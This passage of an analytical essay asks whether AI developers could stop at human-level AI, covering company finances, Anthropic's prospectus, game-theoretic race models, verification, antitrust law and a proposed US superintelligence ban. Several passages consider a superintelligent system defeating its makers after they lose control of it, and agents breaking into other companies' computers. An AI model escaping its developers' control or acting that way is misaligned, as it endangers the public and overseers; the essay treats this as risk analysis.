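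The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI will remain unable to handle the outer layers. Epoch's and Mollick's trials found that today's models are poor at judging what a customer wants, but developers are trying to fix that. An AI that chose projects better than any manager would also shorten the first three weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations change slowly is stronger, because the customer's staff would still have to learn the new software and agree to use it.

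They also do not predict that AI will stay at human level. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but the world they describe in the 2025 essay has AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not expect progress to stop there. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless there is some discontinuity. The newsletter he writes with Kapoor gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan told the researchers that he is not losing sleep over it. In August the two published an essay, listed in their index *At a glance*, with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

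On Mowshowitz's reading, their exception is therefore Anthropic's business plan. Slow adoption gives customers less reason to pay for superhuman AI in the next few years, but it doesn't slow a developer that uses its own models to build the next ones.

### Earning money without a better model

Narayanan has also examined how AI companies might make lasting profits. *Up the Stack*, his essay with the policy scholar Akash Kapur, argues that the market for AI models fits the Bertrand example unusually well. Customers can see from public tests that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google perform alike, and they can easily switch between them. For a growing share of uses, customers don't need the strongest model, because an open-weight one is good enough.

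If margins were low, high sales would not be enough to recover the industry's investment. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines' margins, the companies would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

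For now, AI companies are on what Narayanan and Kapur call an upgrade treadmill. Bigger training runs still produce better models, so each developer spends all its revenue, and more, on the next run. Narayanan and Kapur expect this to slow down, and they think the companies will then profit by making their products hard for customers to leave. An AI that had worked with every team in a company for years would have information about the business that a replacement would lack. They compare it to an employee whom nobody can fire. Companies selling such "digital workers" would be competing for all the money that employers spend on labour, which is much more than they spend on software.

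A developer with such a product could charge well above cost for AI that was no better than its rivals'. In the pricing example, a customer who would lose $30 by switching will pay up to $35 for the ordinary $100 result. The seller earns the same premium as it would from a superior model, and it could do so with a human-level digital worker.

Consumers also care about more than ability. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner, so many users protested that the company brought it back. Most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT rather than from selling direct access to its models. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes or companionship will hardly notice whether it can also prove theorems, and advertisers will pay for that person's attention either way. Developers can therefore use advertising to profit from AI at or below human level.

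But advertising money can also pay for superhuman AI before it has any customers. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make Anthropic's lead short-lived.

Cheap open-weight models take away sales of ordinary work, which a developer that stopped improving its models would depend on. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects the market to split in two. Customers at the frontier of knowledge work would pay high premiums for products built on the best models, and everyone else would be satisfied with open ones. In such a market, a leading developer that stopped at human level would lose those premiums as soon as open models caught up.

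So far, the strongest models have not sold at cost. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% within about six months, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*. At a 70% margin, $30 of every $100 a customer pays covers running costs, and the other $70 can go towards training and profit. Margins this high would be unlikely in a pure price war. Customers may be paying for better results, as in the $35 example. But SemiAnalysis attributes high margins to a shortage of computing power, which Narayanan and Kapur expect to end, and lock-in may already contribute.

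### What the companies earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue has grown extraordinarily fast.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of this was an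 accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

These customers are paying for AI that falls short of an ordinary employee in many respects, so a developer can clearly build a large business below human level. It is less clear whether the developer can keep that business without improving its AI. Anthropic's growth slowed from roughly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz blames this partly on its models, which had looked weaker against OpenAI's, and also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data and a possible summer lull. If he is right about the models, customers respond within months when a rival pulls ahead, but they would have had less reason to respond if neither company had improved its models.

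According to The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel. The agreements with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is more than half of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

This gives a rough idea of whether the company could afford to stop improving its models. Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it could just about pay for its computing power from present sales, with little or nothing left for staff and other costs. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion,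 which over ten years would be more than present sales could cover.

Anthropic therefore has to grow, though it could do so by selling the same AI to more customers and serving them with chips it no longer needed for training. But demand for that AI might fall short. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of defaulting on its debts. An executive who thought a pause would create that risk would have a strong reason to train the next model.

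OpenAI has large obligations of its own, including an October 2025 agreement to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The suppliers and lenders behind AI computing projects also depend on continued growth. The chipmaker Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that it could be liable for $105 billion in connection with an Ohio data centre that OpenAI leases, according to Arab News. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the total for 2023.

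### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists more than 90 pages of risks and states that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Anthropic concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

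Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but wants any further slowdown to cover the whole industry. He thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz is a critic, and the prospectus was written to sell shares. Anthropic also disclosed its pretraining delay in it. Still, a buyer of the shares had little reason to expect a long halt.

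Anthropic's shareholders could not decide the matter by vote. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a single share, held by a company whose members are the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. If fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, and the founders' special share disappears when it ends.

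Founders who wanted to slow down would thus be safe from a shareholder revolt, unlike most chief executives. But they would still need money, and investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. That matters to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills. The arrangement protects a decision to pause only for as long as Anthropic can finance the pause from its own funds.

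Employees have money at stake as well. The investor Deedy Das guessed in 2026 that about 10,000 people, including company founders and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Meta, had each made well over $20 million in the previous five years. Alberto quotes this figure in *How to Think of AI as a Normal Technology*. Das described it as a back-of-the-envelope estimate by an AI, so it may be badly wrong, but large shareholdings are common at these companies, and their owners lose money if growth stalls. Such wealth could also have the opposite effect, since someone with $20 million can afford to resign or to support a pause. Anthropic gives its staff a few extra votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz notes that these votes allow the employees and founders together to overrule the trust.

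### How the stock market took talk of slowing down

Amodei's September essay gave investors a chance to react to the prospect of slower progress. NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%* reported that SoftBank shares fell by as much as 13.2% in early trading on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay appeared. SoftBank is a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest backers. Shares in the memory-chip maker Kioxia fell by up to 9.8%, SK Hynix by about 5% and Samsung by about 4%.

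News reports repeated the 13.2% fall, but SoftBank closed 10.7% down, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. The fall had other causes besides the essay. Altman had postponed OpenAI's public share sale, which delayed SoftBank's chance to turn its stake into cash, and SoftBank had borrowed heavily, including $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The chipmakers are a cleaner test because they sell to the whole industry, and they fell much less. Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, lost 3.7% and then regained most of it.

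A larger fall followed in November without any call to slow down. SoftBank closed 14.5% lower on 20 November, its worst day since August 2024, because investors doubted that the money going into AI would earn enough, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Dips 16% To Log Worst Day In Two Years*. An executive could cite the September fall, over the prospect of slower progress, as a reason to keep moving fast, and the November fall, over the cost of fast progress, as a reason to slow down.

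Investors were evidently also willing to buy into Anthropic after it had slowed down slightly. The company went public on 19 November at $83 a share, after its chief executive had called for pacing and it had disclosed the delay to its next model. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, up 17%. None of these price movements shows how investors would treat a company that promised never to go past human level.

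### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability could make more capable AI less profitable. If a developer has to pay for the harm its models do, a stronger model may cost it more in damages than it earns in sales. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too great to insure. Banks and customers usually avoid risks that no insurer will cover, so a lack of insurance might restrain a developer before any court did.

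Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints concern harms such as encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI could respond with age checks and more careful answers, neither of which would make its next model less capable. A company could also reduce its risk of being sued by customers by keeping its strongest model for internal use, where the model could still speed up AI research.

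Liability does least to deter the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if an accident that cost a trillion dollars would bankrupt it, the company would pay no more for one that cost several trillion. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about investors. He argues that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that possibility gives a buyer no reason to prefer one to the other.

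Customers may do more than courts to make developers cautious. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). An agent that breaks into other companies' computers is a poor product, however capable it is. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on control and to hold back models that customers can't control. But once a developer can control a more capable model well enough to satisfy its customers, it has a commercial reason to sell that model.

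### Microsoft's contract

Microsoft once agreed, as part of its partnership with OpenAI, not to pursue AGI on its own or train a model above a certain size. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) confirms the restriction.

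On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Nine days later Microsoft announced its superintelligence team. The usual account, that Microsoft joined the race as soon as its contract allowed, is therefore broadly correct, but Suleyman said the company had already been working towards self-sufficiency in AI for about a year. The new agreement also still limited the size of any model that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology, though the limit was far above the size of models at the time.

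The episode shows that a contract can keep one of the world's richest companies from building more capable AI. But OpenAI wanted the restriction for its own benefit and kept building such AI itself, so the contract did not restrain the industry as a whole. When the restriction ended, Microsoft made superintelligence its goal rather than human-level AI. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and Microsoft said it would accept less than maximum capability to keep people in control.

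Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, described more ordinary aims in August 2026. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, Farhadi wants Microsoft to build its own frontier models, tune them for particular industries and become self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency doesn't in itself require superintelligence, but Microsoft would need models about as good as those of its supplier, OpenAI. If OpenAI's models go past human level, Microsoft's will have to as well.

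Human level also used to matter in the contract because Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny it. The 2025 agreement gave the decision to a panel of independent experts and required OpenAI to keep paying Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

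In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that neither gains or loses anything under it when AI reaches human level. OpenAI will share its revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

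## Whether one developer can stop while others continue

Suppose that six developers could each build AI beyond human level, and that each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance that at least one builds superhuman AI, even though each developer is very likely to hold back. If one of the six had only a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do would fall to 30%.

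The same arithmetic lies behind the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes it for groups whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of some action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, by an amount equal to the standard error of the estimates, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and about 65% in a group of six. Because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, this can happen even if nobody is greedy or reckless.

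One example comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb, so he broke his vow, confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own project.

People who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by distrusting their own optimism. In one version of the model, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate of the action's value is a full standard error above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse therefore doesn't afflict agents as such. But this remedy works only if everyone uses it, and the companies at the frontier of AI are not a random sample, because they are the ones that chose to carry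 on. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties can't take an action only because they once judged it harmful and stopped preparing for it.

Developers probably don't decide independently. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. An endorsement is easy to make, but the timing shows how closely they watch each other, and they also respond to the same incidents. If all six developers always made the same choice, the chance that all would hold back would be 90%. But a developer whose five rivals have stopped would have the market to itself, which gives it a reason to go ahead. If no two developers ever went ahead together, the chance that all six held back would be only 40%. The chance therefore depends heavily on how each developer's choice affects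 the others, which is the subject of game theory.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m*, and then chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

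A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same level of caution. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Then suppose one team cuts its caution by a tiny amount, *d*.

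- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the team gains *dse*/*m*.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe by *d*. It therefore loses *d*/*n*.

Teams will keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when *se*/*m* equals 1/*n*, which gives:

caution = *m* / (*n* × *e*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

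When the capability range *m* is 1 and the enmity *e* is 0.5, two teams choose a caution of 1, and there is no disaster. With the same values, five teams choose a caution of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster, and six choose one third. Each team is less likely to win when it has more competitors, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same.

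Real developers know a good deal about one another, because they publish test scores and release products. In the model, this knowledge usually increases the risk of disaster. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, but the size of its lead limits its caution. If the leader's caution is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by being less cautious by more than the lead. Winning that way is worth *s* minus the lead to the second team, whereas the leader's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore prevent the challenge only if its caution is no greater than the lead divided by *e*. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a caution of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster with two teams is 42%, compared with zero when they know nothing.

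OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish loss figures and other measurements. Shared measurements would help companies keep an agreement, but if there is no agreement, they also let each company see how close its rivals are.

For a forecast about stopping, the model's biggest omission is the option for a team not to build. It assumes that somebody will build the AI and predicts only how carelessly. It also leaves out laws, agreements and sales made during development, and it treats all teams as equally hostile to one another.

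Its result is less gloomy if disaster is much worse than defeat. Suppose that, compared with winning, a disaster would be ten times as bad for a team as a rival winning safely. The team's enmity is then 0.1, and with *m* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, up to ten teams would all choose complete safety. The prediction of a reckless race therefore depends on teams considering defeat nearly as bad as disaster.

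### Two games with one number changed

Adding the choice not to build changes the problem. In the tables below, developers A and B each decide whether to hold back or race, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary arms race that Katja Grace described, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 10 if neither had raced. This is what people usually have in mind when they say that an AI race is inevitable.

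Now suppose that a developer who races alone may lose control of what it builds, so that winning is worth only 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. In this game, each side does best by copying the other, as in Grace's example of a builder with a fair chance of surviving. The payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which calls the game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between states to superintelligence.

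Holding back can be the better choice for A even if A is not certain that B will do the same. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above about 11%. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth more to A whatever the value of *q*.

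Trust is harder when there are more developers. Suppose there are six, and holding back pays only if all of them do it. If rivals decide independently, a developer must be about 64% sure that each of the other five will hold back to be 11% sure that all of them will. To be 50% sure of all five, it must be about 87% sure of each.

### How likely the winner is to lose

The answer depends on whether racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises that it is worth much less. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. To give such an advantage, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would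 leave little time to learn how to control it. A rival that saw it coming might attack the data centres first. Even if neither happened, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

This is a strong reply to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage and dismisses the danger. But a self-interested player may still build superintelligence, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A country on the verge of superintelligence thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that its rival will build if it does not. It considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control, so it builds because that is the smaller risk.

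The same rule makes stopping less likely when there are six developers. If each of five rivals has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A developer that thought a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe would then build unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 41%.

Few companies have reason to see a competitor's success that way. Suppose one of them thinks it a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, and expects a rival's AI to be as dangerous as its own. If the danger is *r*, the company's expected loss is *r* if it builds and 0.41 × (*r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)) if it holds back. It should hold back if it puts the danger above about 6.5%. The median researcher's estimate of 5 to 10% that Grace cited includes that figure, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above it. But this calculation leaves out revenue, cures and the pleasure of discovery,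 all of which would make a developer accept more danger.

Roussel and colleagues include such a gain in their model of two states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs *C*. A state that races is faster than one that pauses, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the two are level and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's formulas give two thresholds:

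- If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once *C* is above about 1.6.
- If its rival races, a state should pause only once *C* is above about 8.9.

Below 1.6 the states race, and above 8.9 each would stop whatever the other did. Between these figures they are in a stag hunt, where each would stop only if it expected the other to stop too. A state must therefore fear catastrophe far more to stop alone than to stop together with the other. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that winning is worth 0.7 more than losing instead of 1 more, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

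A clear leader finds it easier to stop. If a state has an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the state should pause even if its rival races. The rival should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

The model supports delay more than a permanent stop, because even when both states pause, one of them later builds superintelligence, though more safely. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out everything that happens before superintelligence arrives.

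That last omission matters a great deal for companies, because each model short of the uncontrollable one earns money. The choice to build the next model therefore looks like a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes a stag hunt only when developers believe that the next model could be the uncontrollable one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects this problem with the unilateralist's curse, since even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

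### How far apart the developers are

If the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, any of them that stopped alone would soon fall behind. Suppose a company three months ahead stopped for a year. Its nearest rival would catch up after three months and finish the year nine months ahead. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, the rival's AI could complete tasks almost six times as long as those the stopped company's AI could complete.

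When companies are only months apart, one can stop alone for a few weeks without falling far behind, but hardly for years. OpenAI said its September pause set it back, but it remained among the leaders. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

It is harder to measure how far behind China is. One indication is that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, are six or seven months behind the best closed ones. This comparison covers only one field and only released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models in-house, so the true gap may be larger, unless Chinese companies are also holding models back.

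On this evidence, if every American developer stopped together and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in roughly half a year. It would probably take them longer, because repeating what a leader has done is easier than finding the next advance, and American export controls limit their access to the best chips. American developers could therefore delay together for two or three months and stay ahead, but they would lose their lead if they stopped at human level for decades, unless Chinese developers stopped too.

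China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of a race in its public statements and actions, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200. In a stag hunt, a country that wrongly expects its rival to race has a reason to start racing itself.

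However, Chinese companies could pass human level by following the American leaders a few months behind, even if China has no national plan to reach superintelligence. Amodei's September essay gave China little reason to trust a slowdown, because he wanted to widen the American lead at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

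### What checking could change

Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping its word. In a stag hunt, it works by raising trust. It can be far from perfect and still work, because in the example above A needs to be only 11% sure that B will keep its word.

It can also help in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs in the first table cover three months, after which B discovers that A has been racing. A earns 12 in the first quarter and 1 in each of the next three, because B races too. That makes 15 for the year, compared with 40 if both had held back. A player gains by cheating only if nobody notices for a long time or if a short lead is enough to win for good. People who believe in an intelligence explosion expect a short lead to be enough, so they have the most reason to want breaches discovered within days.

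Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection involves a trade-off. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. The trade-off is worst for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and that a country uses everywhere. AI in general is such a technology, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to check, because it would need huge, visible data centres and its product would not yet be part of the economy.

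This may be true of a separate government project, but today's developers train their best models in the same business that serves their customers. To outsiders, a model slightly past human level would look like any other new model. Katzke and Futerman also accept that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

American companies already have part of what they would need to verify a shared limit on the pace of development, since the evaluator METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. An evaluator trusted by both companies could in principle confirm to each that the other had kept to a limit, without revealing the other's methods. But METR currently checks each company's safety practices, and the companies have not yet made an agreement on pace for it to check.

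### Whether competition law allows an agreement

In the United States, an agreement between companies to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing and pacts to limit output, without looking at their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, a pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and a safety argument would then probably not save it. A court might treat companies quite differently if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

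Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether safety can justify agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all. By contrast, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are therefore lawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view. It also quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies' own statements have put them in a difficult position and that they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

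Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that all promised to meet the same safety standard and not exceed it could face a similar charge.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them under US antitrust law, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News) reports their claim that an agreed slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

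Those statements create a problem for any company in a stag hunt. The natural way out is for each developer to promise to stop if the others do, but a plaintiff would present a public exchange of such promises as evidence of an illegal agreement.

The companies differ on how much government permission they need. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for one. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been holding safety talks for weeks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

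Officials have been cool towards the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. But that statement covers technical warnings, and Mondaq notes that it does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

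Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can, for example, tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A favorable letter would reassure companies about the department's intentions, but customers could still sue. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

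The law thus leaves developers free to stop separately and probably free to share safety research, but it may not let them make a binding promise to stop together. Such a promise would help by making each developer's decision depend on the others'. Permission to make one would matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that say they would slow down if their rivals did. It would not oblige Meta to join them, and Zuckerberg has rejected the idea. It also would not bind developers in China.

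## Whether governments will set a limit

A government can order every developer in its territory to stop at the same point, which competing companies perhaps cannot lawfully agree to do among themselves. No government has given such an order. Legislators and officials have proposed or adopted measures that would forbid superintelligence, slow its development, or require tests or disclosure. Of these, only a prohibition could keep AI at human level permanently. Slowing development would delay AI passing that level, tests would make passing it conditional on the results, and disclosure would give outsiders advance warning.

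### A bill that draws the line at human level

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They changed its central definition before unveiling the bill on 23 September. An early summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they unveiled covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity.

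The first definition would have forbidden human-level AI. The second allows AI that equals people at everything but forbids any further improvement, so taken literally it would stop developers at human level. Neither is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

The word "most" is a rough answer to the problem of uneven abilities. In the earlier example of four skills, the ban would apply just after the second year, when the AI would exceed professionals at three of them. Its mathematics score would already be 200 by then, though it would still be poor at running a project. A developer could dispute which domains count, and whether "human" means an average person or the best one. The early summary extended the ban to AI that somebody could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. Without such a clause, a company could comply with the ban by leaving one skill untrained until it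 wanted to use it.

The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Courts could dissolve a company that broke the law and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would have to seek similar bans abroad.

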